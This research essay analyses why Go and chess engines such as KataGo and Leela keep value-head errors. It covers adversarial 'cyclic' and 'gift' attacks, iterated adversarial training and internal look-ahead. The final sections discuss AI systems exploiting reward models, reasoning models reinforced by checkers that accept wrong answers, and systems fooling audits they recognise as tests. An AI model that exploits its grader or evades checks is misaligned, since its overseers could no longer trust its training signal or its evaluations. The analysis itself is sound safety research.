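### When the two heads disagree

A program can play well while its value head is badly wrong about many positions. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained AlphaZero on games small enough for a computer to solve, so they could check its scores against the true values. AlphaZero learned to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, but when they checked every legal position, they found that its value head sometimes confidently predicted a loss in a won position or a win in a lost one. About 4 per cent of positions had errors close to the maximum possible. The errors were largest in positions AlphaZero had seldom or never visited in training.

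The two heads also contradicted each other. In one example the policy head chose the winning move while the value head predicted a loss. Grupen and colleagues call this policy-value misalignment, and they explain it by the training loss, which penalises each head's errors separately and never requires the heads to agree. To measure it, they turned the values of the positions after each move into a second set of move probabilities,

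$$\pi_v(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{v(s'_a)}}{\sum_b e^{v(s'_b)}}$$

where *s*′<sub>a</sub> is the position after move *a*, and calculated how far the probabilities that AlphaZero normally plays from diverge from these.

This measure overstates the disagreement somewhat. Values lie between −1 and +1, so the formula cannot make one move more than about 7.4 times as likely as another. If one move out of seven wins and the other six lose, a perfect value head gives the winning move a probability of only 55 per cent. A perfect policy head gives it 100 per cent, so the divergence is 0.59 even though both heads are right. For Connect Four, where a position has at most seven moves, Grupen and colleagues report an average divergence of 0.975 in positions they had selected for their large value errors. The comparison with the true values doesn't have this weakness, so it is better evidence that the value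 head was wrong.

In the larger games they couldn't check every position, so they searched for errors by making AlphaZero play the move it rated *worst* at every turn. In 100,000 such games of Connect Four, they found more than 50,000 endgame positions with large value errors. In a four-by-four version of tic-tac-toe, they found more than 10,000.

Grupen and colleagues conclude that search masks these faults. Their results show that AlphaZero's value head has many large errors, but not that its search tends to pick them out. They reached most of the errors in the larger games by doing the opposite of what the search recommended for both players. Some of the errors also can't attract a search, because a player who mistakes a won position for a lost one will avoid it. A planner that could reach any position might find the overrated ones easily, but AlphaZero has to reach them through sensible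 moves by both sides.

Chess provides many cases in which the value head is right and the policy head is wrong. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied Leela's network without search and collected 8,648 puzzles in which it chose the correct move at an intermediate layer but not in its final output. Most of these moves were sacrifices, and in 68 per cent of the puzzles the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network to give less weight to safety, it found the correct move in 71.7 per cent of them.

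In 97.0 per cent of these puzzles, the value head rated the position after the correct move better than the position after the policy head's choice. A search guided by the value head would therefore usually correct the policy head's mistake rather than exploit an error in the value head. Sandmann and colleagues report that the search results on which the policy head trains would put almost all their weight on the solution.

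But these puzzles each have one clearly winning move, so the true difference between moves is large and ordinary errors seldom hide it. The 97 per cent figure also comes from comparing only two moves in each puzzle. To find out how often the value head misleads the search, someone would have to score every legal move and check whether the highest-scoring one was really the best.

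## Which errors self-play training corrects and which it leaves

Self-play training corrects a position's score by playing games through that position and comparing the score with the results. It can therefore correct scores only for positions that the engine reaches in its own games, and the correction depends on how both players play from there.

### One overrated position

Suppose the value head scores a position at +0.9 for Black, although White can win by capturing a large group. Each time a training game passes through the position, training moves the score towards the result. Under AlphaGo Zero's squared penalty, the size of the step is proportional to the gap between the two. A win for Black leaves a gap of 0.1 and a loss leaves a gap of 1.9, so one loss lowers the score as much as 19 wins raise it. The score settles at

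$$v = 1 - 2f$$

where *f* is the share of these games that Black loses. If White always finds the capture, the score falls to −1, which is the true value. If White finds it in one game in 20, the score stays at +0.9. If White finds it in one game in 100, training *raises* the score to +0.98, even though the position is lost.

White's search uses the same value head, so at first White finds the capture only by searching all the way to it or by trying an odd move at random. After a few successes, the correction can reinforce itself as the search visits the capture more often, the policy head gives it a higher probability, White plays it more, and *f* rises.

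But the falling score also changes which moves Black plays. If Black has an alternative worth +0.3, Black will mostly stop playing into the overrated position once its score drops below +0.3. Few games will then reach that position, so training has little data for lowering its score the rest of the way to −1. The remaining error does little harm in self-play, but it could mislead Black in a game where every other move scores −0.6. This is a deduction from the training rule rather than a measured result.

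If the position never arises in self-play, there is no game result to correct its score, though training on other positions may raise or lower it because the same parameters score them all. If the position arises but White never attacks the group, Black keeps winning and training reinforces the error.

### Why self-play leaves rings uncorrected

The best-supported part of the explanation for errors about rings is that rings rarely arise. Wu estimates that fewer than one game in a thousand contains a large ring whose safety is in doubt, though this is a developer's judgement and not a published count. In the forum discussion of *Beyond the Board*, FAR AI's 2024 summary of its later attacks, he adds that there are a vast number of kinds of fights around rings. A ring can have a big eye, a small eye or no eye. The stones inside it can be alive, dead or unsettled. The fight may be a race for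 liberties against an outside group, an attempt to make eyes, or both. He thinks too little of what the network learns from ordinary fights carries over to rings, and self-play produces too few rings to make up for it.

Self-play may have given KataGo few examples of each kind of position involving a ring. If one game in a thousand had a ring whose survival was in doubt, Wu's original run of 4.2 million games would have included about 4,200 such games. If we allow three options each for the ring's size, its eye, the stones inside it and the kind of race, and two each for whether it is solidly connected and whether a repeating capture is involved, there are 324 kinds of position, with an average of about 13 games each. KataGo has played many more games since, but some kinds will be much rarer than others.

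The results of those few games may confirm the error because neither copy of KataGo attacks the ring, but this is conjecture. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues name self-play as a likely cause of the weakness. They suggest that playing an opponent that is equally strong and reasons the same way may discourage exploration and leave the engine with a method of judging groups that fails on rings.

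KataGo's later training gives some reason to think that rarity matters more. Some of the self-play games started from ring positions, and the network got better at playing them. If neither copy could ever find the capture, those games would have confirmed the error. But the attack was already under way when these games started, so the capture may have been close enough for the search to find. Both copies could still miss the danger at an earlier stage.

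### The errors that survive

Wang and colleagues expected KataGo's weaknesses to be hard to find, because self-play tends to discover easy exploits and train the engine against them. An idealised form of self-play provably converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real self-play has no such guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who keeps learning to beat its latest strategy can loop through the same three moves forever. Other researchers had argued that such loops become less common in games like Go as the players get stronger, but the cyclic adversary forms one with a superhuman engine, since it beats KataGo and loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats.

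There is some evidence that ordinary training removes weaknesses, since an attack that worked on an early KataGo checkpoint did not transfer well to later ones. But the later networks could have had different errors rather than fewer, and Wang and colleagues suggest that each checkpoint has its own weaknesses.

If self-play removes the easy exploits, the remaining errors are disproportionately in positions that the engine does not reach by itself. As an invented example, suppose an engine starts with 500 errors in positions its own play reaches and 500 elsewhere. If training corrects 95 per cent of the first group and 5 per cent of the second, 25 and 475 remain. An attacker who finds one of the remaining errors at random will nearly always find one in a position that the engine would not have reached by itself.

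Self-play training corrects many of the errors an engine plays into, which makes it difficult to infer from a successful attack how the engine's own search behaves. Suppose the search in one version of KataGo were strongly drawn to overrated positions and the search in another were not. The first would play into its errors during training and lose whenever its opponent, a copy of itself, punished them, so training would correct many of them. Both versions could finish training with most of their remaining errors in positions they don't reach, and an outside attacker would then find the same kind of weakness in each.

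The protection is also limited to conditions like those of training. In Wu's main run, a full search used at most 1,000 simulations per move. A search of ten million visits examines positions that those smaller searches would not have reached, so self-play has had little chance to correct an error that misleads only the larger search.

Self-play also leaves some errors in ordinary games. *Updates and a New Run*, a post about KataGo's earlier development on the blog of the trading firm Jane Street, lists large-scale fights and certain unusual shapes as known weaknesses of superhuman engines in such games. It also describes Igo Hatsuyoron 120, a famous composed problem that earlier engines got almost completely wrong. Go programmers therefore knew that value errors were common before anyone had trained an adversary to find them.

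### Repairing the evaluator or the planner

In the debate about diamond-making agents, the answerer and the critic disagreed about what corrections do to the rest of an agent. Suppose an agent carries out a trick that its value function rates highly, and the people training it give it a bad mark. Training could repair the value function so that it no longer rates the trick highly, and could also change the planner so that the agent stops proposing such tricks.

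The answerer expects training mostly to repair the value function, because that is what receives the negative feedback. In their example, the agent finds a new trick about every 100 training steps, and the value function takes 50 steps to learn that the trick is bad. During those 50 steps, high scores reinforce the planner's habit of trying odd things. For the next 50 or so, nothing reinforces or penalises the habit, and then the agent finds another trick. The answerer thinks that reinforcement half of the time could be enough to sustain the habit.

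The critic thinks the habit would fade because it gains the agent nothing on balance, while habits that lead to real diamonds are rewarded repeatedly and come to control more of the agent's decisions. The critic also doesn't expect training to teach the planner a list of holes to avoid, because the agent was never looking for them.

They disagree about what happens when conditions change after training. The answerer expects a new environment to create errors in the value function that training never corrected, and expects a planner that still searches for high scores to find them. A planner that has only learned to avoid the old errors is not much safer, since avoiding one type of fake diamond won't stop it from finding another. The answerer considers penalising the planner as well as correcting the value function, but expects this to make the agent explore less and to generalise no better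 than the corrected value function.

The critic thinks that new exploitable errors appear, but that the agent keeps doing the kinds of things that got it diamonds before. The critic also expects the value function to keep learning after deployment, unlike KataGo's.

KataGo's training corrects the evaluator directly and the planner indirectly. After a lost game, training lowers the value head's scores for the loser's positions. The policy head is not penalised for the loss, but later searches visit the moves leading to those positions less often, and the policy head learns from the visit counts. The rule that directs simulations towards moves with high average scores is a fixed formula, so training cannot weaken it as the critic expects a habit to weaken. If the answerer is right about planners of this kind, KataGo should be just as likely to act on the next error after one is corrected.

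### Training KataGo on rings

In mid-December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with a cyclic attack already in progress to start 0.08 per cent of its self-play games. As Go players online found other kinds of ring that fooled the engine, Wu added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a per cent.

This was enough to stop the original adversary. It won none of 50 games against a May 2023 KataGo network using 32 visits per move, although a sample that small can't rule out a true win rate of up to 7 per cent. FAR AI reports that the same network, without any search, won 94.1 per cent of 2,000 games against the adversary, and that it had become better at defending the ring.

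Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary against the improved networks for another 1,155 GPU-days, about half as many as the original attack had used. It started winning again with a slightly different ring. Tseng and colleagues later did the same with networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had received more than twice as much training on ring positions. Before the May 2024 network was released, Wu had also added positions from the newest attacks to KataGo's training.

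| KataGo network | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Original cyclic | 32 | 0% |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |

The result at 100,000 visits comes from only 40 games. Each network faced an adversary trained specifically against it, so the rise from 27 to 56 per cent doesn't mean that the May 2024 network was worse than its predecessor. The 27 per cent figure comes from FAR AI. None of the retrained adversaries came close to the original's 97 per cent against undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits, and they needed more computation for each percentage point. Wang and colleagues think that with much more training of this kind, KataGo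 might eventually take too much computation to exploit.

These results fit the idea that training corrects the evaluator piece by piece. The starting positions already contained a ring under attack, so they could teach KataGo how to play once a ring existed but gave it little opportunity to learn not to build one. Later adversaries still got it to build rings of kinds it had not yet learned to judge. The results don't settle the dispute about planners, because an adversary steered these games towards the evaluator's remaining errors, and the critic accepts that an agent can fail when someone else does the steering.

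### The gift attack

The gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and can't capture one in return, does not use rings. Tseng and colleagues started from an early version of the cyclic adversary, saved before it had learned to build rings, and trained it against the December 2023 network with 6 per cent of the computation used to train that network. The resulting adversary won 91 per cent of its games against KataGo with 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues consider this network superhuman at 64.

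Superko, the rule against repeating an earlier board position, stops KataGo from recapturing. *Beyond the Board* shows that the adversary uses the time it gains to rescue a group that had seemed dead.

KataGo trained under superko rules, and its network's input marks the moves that superko forbids. Tseng and colleagues add that the gift would not benefit KataGo even without the rule. A reader in the forum discussion suggested that the disaster might lie too many moves ahead for KataGo to detect. Wu replied that the policy and value heads both miss it even when it is only two or three moves away.

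Wu's best guess is that the network has overgeneralized. Similar shapes come up fairly often in ordinary games, but the stones are usually played in a different order, so superko doesn't matter and the shape is harmless. When he changed the superko setting in positions from the attack, the network's predictions stayed the same.

If he is right, an error can survive even though similar-looking positions come up often in self-play. Suppose a shape is harmless 999 times in 1,000 and loses the game once, and the network cannot tell the cases apart. If the engine wins all the harmless cases, the average result is +0.998, and training will push the score for every case towards that figure. More games of the same kind wouldn't help, because the network has to learn the feature that separates out the dangerous case, and training only weakly pushes it to learn a feature that matters so rarely.

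The gift looks more like an engine exploiting its own evaluator than an undefended ring does, because KataGo itself starts the losing sequence. But, as with the undefended rings, KataGo may have chosen the gift only because many moves scored about the same. A win rate cannot show whether the evaluator's mistake raised the gift's score above those of sound moves.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

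KataGo's developers had added only a small share of ring positions, because they didn't want to weaken its ordinary play. Tseng and colleagues accepted some weakening in return for a stronger defence. Starting with the original KataGo network and cyclic adversary, they trained KataGo on 82 per cent self-play and 18 per cent games against a frozen copy of the adversary. When KataGo stopped improving, they trained the adversary against the new KataGo, and they repeated this for nine rounds. Playing whole games against the adversary gave KataGo a chance to learn to avoid rings as well as to defend them.

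In each round, KataGo soon won more than 95 per cent of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training on, although it rarely reached 100 per cent. It also continued to beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. But the adversary trained in the last round won 42 per cent of its games against the final network, even when that network used 65,536 visits. Training this adversary took about a quarter of the computation used to train the network.

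Every adversary in the series used a ring. The rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them, and the last adversary's ring tended to have a very small group inside it. A human who understands one ring more or less understands them all and finds the variants about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo's defence against one variant carried over only partly to the next.

Tseng and colleagues also trained a new adversary from the early version that did not yet use rings, without giving it access to any of the intermediate networks, and it again discovered a ring attack. According to *Iterated adversarial training*, the attack begins by getting KataGo to form pairs of stones with a gap between them, a shape called a bamboo joint that strong players value for its firm connection. The ring grows out of these joints. KataGo thus enters the trap through moves that are usually good,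 and this alone could explain why it builds the ring, even if it isn't drawn to positions that it overrates.

This adversary won 81 per cent of its games against the final network at 512 visits, though it was trained with less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the network. At 4,096 visits it won only 4 per cent, and its progress had stalled. The original adversary's attack on undefended KataGo had carried over quickly to larger searches, so the nine rounds did give some protection at those search sizes.

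Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defences. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest developing attacks that take less computation to find, so that KataGo could train against a much larger variety, or methods that let it learn more from each attack. Both teams also suggest training against a population of different players, which might include one that doesn't share KataGo's blind spots.

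Extra training can also introduce errors. Studying other kinds of games, Korkmaz found that training agents to withstand small changes in their inputs made their value estimates less accurate and often too high (*Supplementary Material of How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*).

### A different kind of network

All the engines known to fall for rings use, or probably use, convolutional networks, and Wu's explanation of the error depends on how such networks pass information from point to point. Tseng and colleagues tested this explanation by training an engine with a vision transformer, a network in which each part of the board can draw directly on information from every other part. The engine learned only from self-play, for 563 GPU-days. With 32,768 visits, it played at about the level of the best humans and won two of three games against professionals.

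An adversary retrained against this transformer engine won 78 per cent of its games at 65,536 visits. The original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, still won 2.5 per cent at 512 visits. The engine also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11, where information travels a shorter distance.

Convolution therefore can't be the whole explanation, and Tseng and colleagues conclude that the cause is either AlphaZero-style self-play or deep learning more generally. Their experiment can't separate the two, because the transformer also learned from self-play. They leave open whether a much deeper transformer would do better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. Tseng and colleagues describe that network as more robust to rings but still vulnerable.

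### KataGo in 2026

KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes training to fix particular misjudgements as continuing through 2025. KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* was trained on games that began from a wide variety of positions, including blind spots identified by hand.

KataGo also released transformer networks in 2026. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports fewer misreadings of complicated fights after the company switched its Go analysis service to one of them. This is a vendor's account of ordinary analysis. Nobody seems to have published an attack on the new networks, so how well they withstand rings or gifts is unknown. The latest published result on KataGo's main networks is still the 56 per cent against the May 2024 version, and the earlier transformer's results are a reason not to assume that the new design has solved the problem.

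Wu doubts that the particular ring an adversary uses means much. Once an adversary finds a variant that wins, its training gives it little incentive to find others, so each adversary probably finds one or two errors out of many. KataGo therefore has more errors than the successful attacks reveal. The attacks also show that its training generalises poorly, since networks trained on many rings kept losing to new ones.

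However, the number of errors an engine has is separate from how strongly its search favours them. An engine could overrate a million positions and play into them no more often than an equally strong engine that evaluates them correctly, while another could overrate only ten and play into them whenever possible. The win rates don't distinguish these cases, because the adversary does much of the steering towards the overrated positions.

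Comparing KataGo's networks from before December 2022 with later ones would be more direct, because the older networks misjudge many rings that the later ones defend well. If the older networks built these rings more often in ordinary games without an adversary, that would be evidence that the mistaken scores lead them to do so. The comparison would have to account for everything else that changed between the versions, and for the restraining effect of the imagined opponent.

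## What a policy trained to imitate search inherits

KataGo's policy head is a distilled policy, a network trained to output directly the moves a search would have chosen. KataGo can play strongly from this head alone, so its games without search show which of a search's errors remain.

### How an overrated move becomes a habit

The policy head's part of the training loss compares its probability for each move, *p*(*a*), with its training target, π(*a*), the share of the search's visits that went to that move:

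$$l_p = -\sum_a \pi(a)\,\log p(a)$$

The head computes its probabilities from a raw score for each move, and a training step changes each score in proportion to π(*a*) − *p*(*a*). A move's score therefore rises if its share of the search's visits was larger than the probability the head gave it.

In the following invented example, move A wins and the other two lose, but the value head overrates the positions after B. The visit counts are roughly what KataGo's search rule would produce from these averages.

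| Move | True value | Average in the search | Policy before training | Visits | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +0.3 | 0.60 | 60 | 0.075 |
| B | −1 | +0.6 | 0.30 | 730 | 0.9125 |
| C | −1 | +0.3 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.0125 |

The loss is 1.17 with the old probabilities and would fall to its minimum of 0.33 if the head's output matched the target exactly. The game trains the policy head to prefer B even if the engine plays B and loses.

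Later searches can undo this. Suppose the policy head has copied the target and the value head then learns to score B at −1. The next 800-visit search will give B only about 20 visits, and training will start to lower the probability the policy head gives B.

But suppose the value head only learns to rate the three moves equally. When the averages are equal, the search rule divides its visits almost exactly in proportion to the policy head's own probabilities, so B gets about 730 visits again. The new target matches what the policy head already does, and the preference survives although the value head no longer puts B ahead of A. (KataGo's random noise and its removal of exploratory visits would disturb this somewhat.)

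The same reasoning applies to KataGo's games with search. Late in a cyclic attack, KataGo rates nearly every move as winning, so its visits mostly follow the policy head. It may then leave the ring undefended because the policy head favors other moves, not because its search picked out an overrated move. This is a deduction from the search rule, and nobody seems to have measured how much of KataGo's play in these positions comes from the policy head.

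### Inheriting the results or the process

A chess student who memorises a teacher's opening moves also memorises the teacher's mistakes, and will repeat them without knowing why the teacher made them. But the student won't make the new mistakes that the teacher's way of thinking would lead to in an unfamiliar opening, unless the student also learns how the teacher evaluates positions and chooses between them.

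A policy trained to imitate a search can inherit a fixed tendency to play moves that the search overrated. It inherits the process of selecting for such errors only if it scores possible outcomes internally and chooses between them by those scores.

The difference between learning habits and learning to compare outcomes matters most when conditions change. Suppose a planner makes Liemonds because its value function can't distinguish them from diamonds, and engineers train a policy to imitate it. If the policy has learned only habits, it will keep making Liemonds even if someone repairs the planner's value function, but it can't search for a second kind of fake diamond. A policy that has learned to compare outcomes might find the second kind on its own.

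Sandmann and colleagues suggest that language models trained to reason also learn by distillation. The model writes several chains of thought for a problem, a checker grades the final answers, and training makes the chains with accepted answers more likely. Unlike tree search, this process doesn't use value estimates to correct the model's initial preferences, so the model's existing habits determine how often it finds a correct chain. If the checker wrongly accepts some answers, training would reinforce the chains that led to them. This alone would not make the model look for further errors in the checker.

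### KataGo without search

When KataGo plays from its policy head alone, the value head has no influence on the move, so replacing the value head's score with a random number would not change the game.

Wang and colleagues also found KataGo easiest to beat in this setting, partly because their adversary predicts KataGo's moves from the policy head. But the size of the adversary's advantage matters less here than the fact that it won every game against a player that runs no explicit search over scored moves.

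An agent can therefore be very easy to exploit without searching against an evaluator. A program that always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors evaluates nothing, yet it loses every game to an opponent who has noticed the pattern. The answerer in the LessWrong debate would probably agree, since they exempted Gato and language models on the grounds that these predict actions and have no planner. KataGo's bare policy head predicts the actions of a search, so by the same reasoning someone else has to supply any inputs designed to fool it.

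The value head may still have contributed to these losses during training. If searches misjudged rings, the policy head learned to imitate the moves they chose. The two heads also share most of the network, so a fault in how the shared layers represent rings could affect both directly. The policy head can also inherit corrections, as it did when training on ring positions let a later KataGo beat the original adversary without search.

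### Evidence of look-ahead inside a chess network

A network trained to reproduce a search's choices might learn to look ahead in its own layers. The argument from the games without search assumes that the network does no such internal search. The best evidence on whether it does comes from chess.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a policy network from Leela Chess Zero. The network reaches a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess without external search. It is a particularly clear case of distillation because it learned from the recorded searches of an earlier network. It has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores for a particular square.

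The team collected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network does not. In each, the player makes the first and third moves, and the opponent makes the second. If Leela looks ahead, information about the third move should affect its choice of the first.

To test this, they made a slightly altered copy of each board, choosing changes that affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They ran Leela on both boards and used a method called activation patching to copy the activations of one square, at one layer, from the altered run into the original run. If Leela then gives the correct move a much lower probability, the replaced activations held information that it needed.

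Replacing the layer 10 activations on the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The reduction averaged only 0.55 for the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square. That would lower 50 per cent to about 37 per cent.

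They also traced how this information reaches the first move. One attention head, a component that passes information between squares, often passed it from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Cutting this connection, one of about 1.5 million in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. When the team stopped the heads for the relevant piece from passing on information about the third move's consequences, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the longer puzzles.

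Finally, they trained a simple probe to predict the third move from Leela's activations. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on a network with random parameters.

Jenner and colleagues conclude that Leela looks ahead in some complex positions. They chose puzzles in which look-ahead was likely, so they don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. They also followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares several. Looking along one line can help a network recognise a good move even if the network doesn't score that line or compare it with another.

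### Does the network compare outcomes?

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended this work to longer lines and to positions with a choice between two lines. Cruz found traces of moves up to the seventh, although the probe's accuracy was low at that distance. He also collected 609 puzzles in which Leela gave each of two good first moves a probability of about a half. When he disrupted the square of the third move in one line, Leela often became more likely to choose the first move of the other line.

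This is the closest result to an internal comparison, but it has a simpler explanation. The probabilities of all the moves have to add up to one, so anything that lowers one move's probability raises the others. The experiment supports the claim that Leela represents two continuations, but not that it estimates the outcome of each and picks the better one. Cruz says he cannot determine whether the network is planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

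Sandmann and colleagues found look-ahead in the same network even when it chose the wrong move. In their "forgotten" puzzles, the network has the solution at an intermediate layer and then loses it. A probe could still predict the third move in these puzzles with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles the network solved. In 63.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first just before the last step of the final layer.

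In one position, White can force checkmate by sacrificing the queen. The policy head gives the sacrifice 29 per cent and another queen capture 64 per cent. When run on the position after each move, the value head gives White a 100 per cent chance of winning after the sacrifice and 0.3 per cent after the other capture. But in the original position, it gives White an 82 per cent chance of *losing*. If the network had compared the two outcomes internally using scores similar to its value head's, it should have chosen the sacrifice and rated the original position as won.

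Two other published examples show the same jump in the value head's score after the correct move. The researchers selected all three puzzles because the policy head failed to solve them, so the examples can't rule out a comparison in puzzles it solves. They do show that a network can look ahead and then choose a move its own value head would reject. Grupen and colleagues reduced a similar disagreement between AlphaZero's two heads by up to 76 per cent with a modified training method.

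When Sandmann and colleagues made the network give less weight to safety, it also solved more of a general set of 10,000 puzzles, rising from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent. This could mean that they changed an internal scoring of future positions. But they measured safety only one move ahead, using a hand-written formula from the engine Stockfish, so they may just have changed which moves the network tends to choose.

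Work outside chess leaves the same gap. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier study in which a network's activations encoded the sequence of box moves needed to solve a level of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game. It calls both this result and the Leela result task-specific and limited to a fixed horizon. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) says the chess studies identify particular mechanisms but not the whole algorithm. On one very large level, the Sokoban network it examines could not extend its plan beyond 10 to 15 squares.

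A written plan is even weaker evidence of search. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) tested a language model that had learned a game on a three-by-three board. In one case, the model wrote a plan to force a win in which the opponent replied on an occupied square, but the move it chose was optimal. The paper takes this as a sign that the model was responding to features of the prompt rather than searching through real positions.

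None of these results shows that a network chooses between outcomes by comparing internal estimates of their value. To show that, researchers would have to find activations that represent how good a future position is, increase them for one line of play but not another, and check whether the network switched to the first move of that line. They would also have to show that the switch depended on the estimated outcome, not just on how familiar or forceful the move looked.

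### Whether an imitation of search generalizes like search

The essay *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* gives a reason to expect no such comparison. It defines search as evaluating several candidates before returning the best one. Other alignment writers had argued that training will produce networks that search internally, because a search procedure and a simple objective are shorter to describe than a separate response for every situation.

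The essay replies that a short description is no advantage if the amount of computation is fixed. A network has a limited number of steps, and those it uses to weigh candidates are unavailable for better direct rules. The essay allows that training might still produce an internal search where there are few regularities to exploit, as in randomly generated mazes. Sharp tactical positions in chess may be another case, because one misplaced piece can change the best move.

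In the discussion below the essay, its author was less sure about AlphaZero's policy network, expecting that it doesn't search but might fail in similar ways in unfamiliar situations because it had learned to imitate a search. Another participant, who defined search more broadly, thought the network was as clear an example of search as any current system. Under that definition, a network could count as searching without ever scoring two options and comparing them, and error selection depends on that comparison.

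The chess results partly answer the author's question. Sandmann and colleagues tested the search that Leela uses in training on the forgotten puzzles. It put an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits on the correct move, which received the most visits in 99.4 per cent of the puzzles. They think such positions probably never occurred in training. The search found the solution in these unfamiliar positions, but the policy followed a general preference for safe moves, so it did not generalize in the same way as the search it was trained to imitate.

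This shows that the two can differ, but not how often, because all the puzzles were ones the policy head had failed. In Go, the bare policy head and KataGo with 4,096 visits fail in much the same way against rings. But they use the same network, so a shared error explains the similarity just as well as imitation does.

Researchers could plant an error to test whether the policy has learned only habits or also an internal evaluator. They could make a value head overrate some harmless shape, then train a new policy network on the resulting searches, leaving out one class of positions. If the policy had learned only habits, it should play toward the shape less reliably than the search does in those positions, especially where reaching it takes an unfamiliar sequence of moves. If it played toward the shape as reliably as the search by new routes, that would be a reason to look for an internal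 evaluator.

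## Whether the attacker can stand in for the agent's own planner

FAR AI argues that the Go results also apply to AI systems that people train or check using other AI systems. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) calls the system that will eventually act in the world the main system, and those used to train or check it helpers. One common helper is a reward model, a network that learns from human judgements and then scores the main system's answers in people's place.

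### The helper-model argument

FAR AI's best guess is that a moderately well-resourced attacker can exploit any current machine-learning system that does a non-trivial task. It knew of none that had withstood a well-resourced attack. The Go results support this guess more strongly because FAR AI had expected Go engines to be unusually hard to exploit. People mainly want a Go engine to resist an opponent, and its search should catch some of the network's mistakes, but a reward model usually has neither advantage.

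During training, a main system is rewarded for high scores from its helper. If the helper overrates some bad answers, and these are easier to produce than good ones, training will favour them. Such errors don't seem hard to find, since many methods for fooling a network are much simpler than the network itself, and the Go adversary needed only a fraction of the computation used to train its victim. FAR AI therefore expects the main system to exploit the helper and come out of training misaligned. It also argues in its write-up of the Go attacks, *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, that the main system will get a higher rating by exploiting a vulnerable helper than by doing its task.

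FAR AI's argument doesn't require the main system to want high scores. The adversary may just be gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training. It can push a system towards the helper's errors even if the system never looks for them. The argument is therefore about a training process selecting errors over many updates, while the answerer in the LessWrong debate was talking about an agent choosing between plans.

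FAR AI also discusses the engine's own search, but as a possible way to make the network more robust. It calls the results mixed because search defeated the pass attack but not the cyclic one.

### When FAR AI expects exploitation

The risk depends on whether the main system has an incentive to exploit the helper and whether it can. FAR AI rates five uses of a helper on both factors and calls the ratings subjective.

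| Use of the helper | Ability to exploit it | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model that scores the main system in training | Medium | High | High |
| AI assistance for humans who judge the main system | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation, then answering harder questions by consulting copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
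| Tool for auditing the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The main system has the most incentive to exploit a helper when the helper's output is the training signal. It has little incentive under imitation, because training only rewards it for matching the demonstrations. Its ability to exploit the helper depends on how much computation it can use and how much information it has about the helper. It might have only rough information about the kind of test it will face, or it might be able to query the helper freely or read the helper's parameters.

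An auditing tool gives no training signal, but developers whose expensive system fails one check will probably adjust the training and try again rather than abandon it. If a check wrongly passes 5 per cent of bad systems and each attempt is independent, a developer who makes 20 attempts has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one bad system through. FAR AI adds that a system with long-term aims might try to fool a check if it understood it was being tested.

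The fourth row of the table comes closest to an agent exploiting itself. A model that consults copies of itself is in a good position to find questions that make those copies fail, but it has a reason not to ask them, because a bad answer from a copy would make its own answer worse. An agent that plans with its own evaluator has much the same reason not to fool it, as Turner argued, provided it can recognise which inputs are dangerous.

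The risk is also lower if the helper keeps learning. When people notice that a main system is exploiting a reward model, they can correct the reward model, so its weakness may only mean they have to supply more corrections. The reward model also only has to be right about the answers the main system is currently likely to give. But people have to notice the problem before the main system has learned too much from it, and they can be fooled too, as by the systems FAR AI mentions that learned to look as if they were grasping an object. KataGo's nine rounds of attack and defence are another reason for caution, because each correction dealt with known rings and the next adversary found a different one.

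FAR AI acknowledges that most known failures of this kind look like incompetence and that an incompetent system is unlikely to be a grave danger by itself. But it worries about a capable main system that learns from an incompetent helper.

### Three relations to the same evaluator

The Go adversary can serve as a model of an agent's own planner only if the two are alike in the ways that made the attack work.

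| | Go adversary | Engine's own search | Grader-optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it maximizes | Its chance of beating the victim | The average score of its moves, as an estimate of winning | The evaluator's output |
| Access to the evaluator | Can query the victim's network, but uses only its policy head | Gets a value-head score for each new position | Can score any plan it thinks of, and may study the evaluator |
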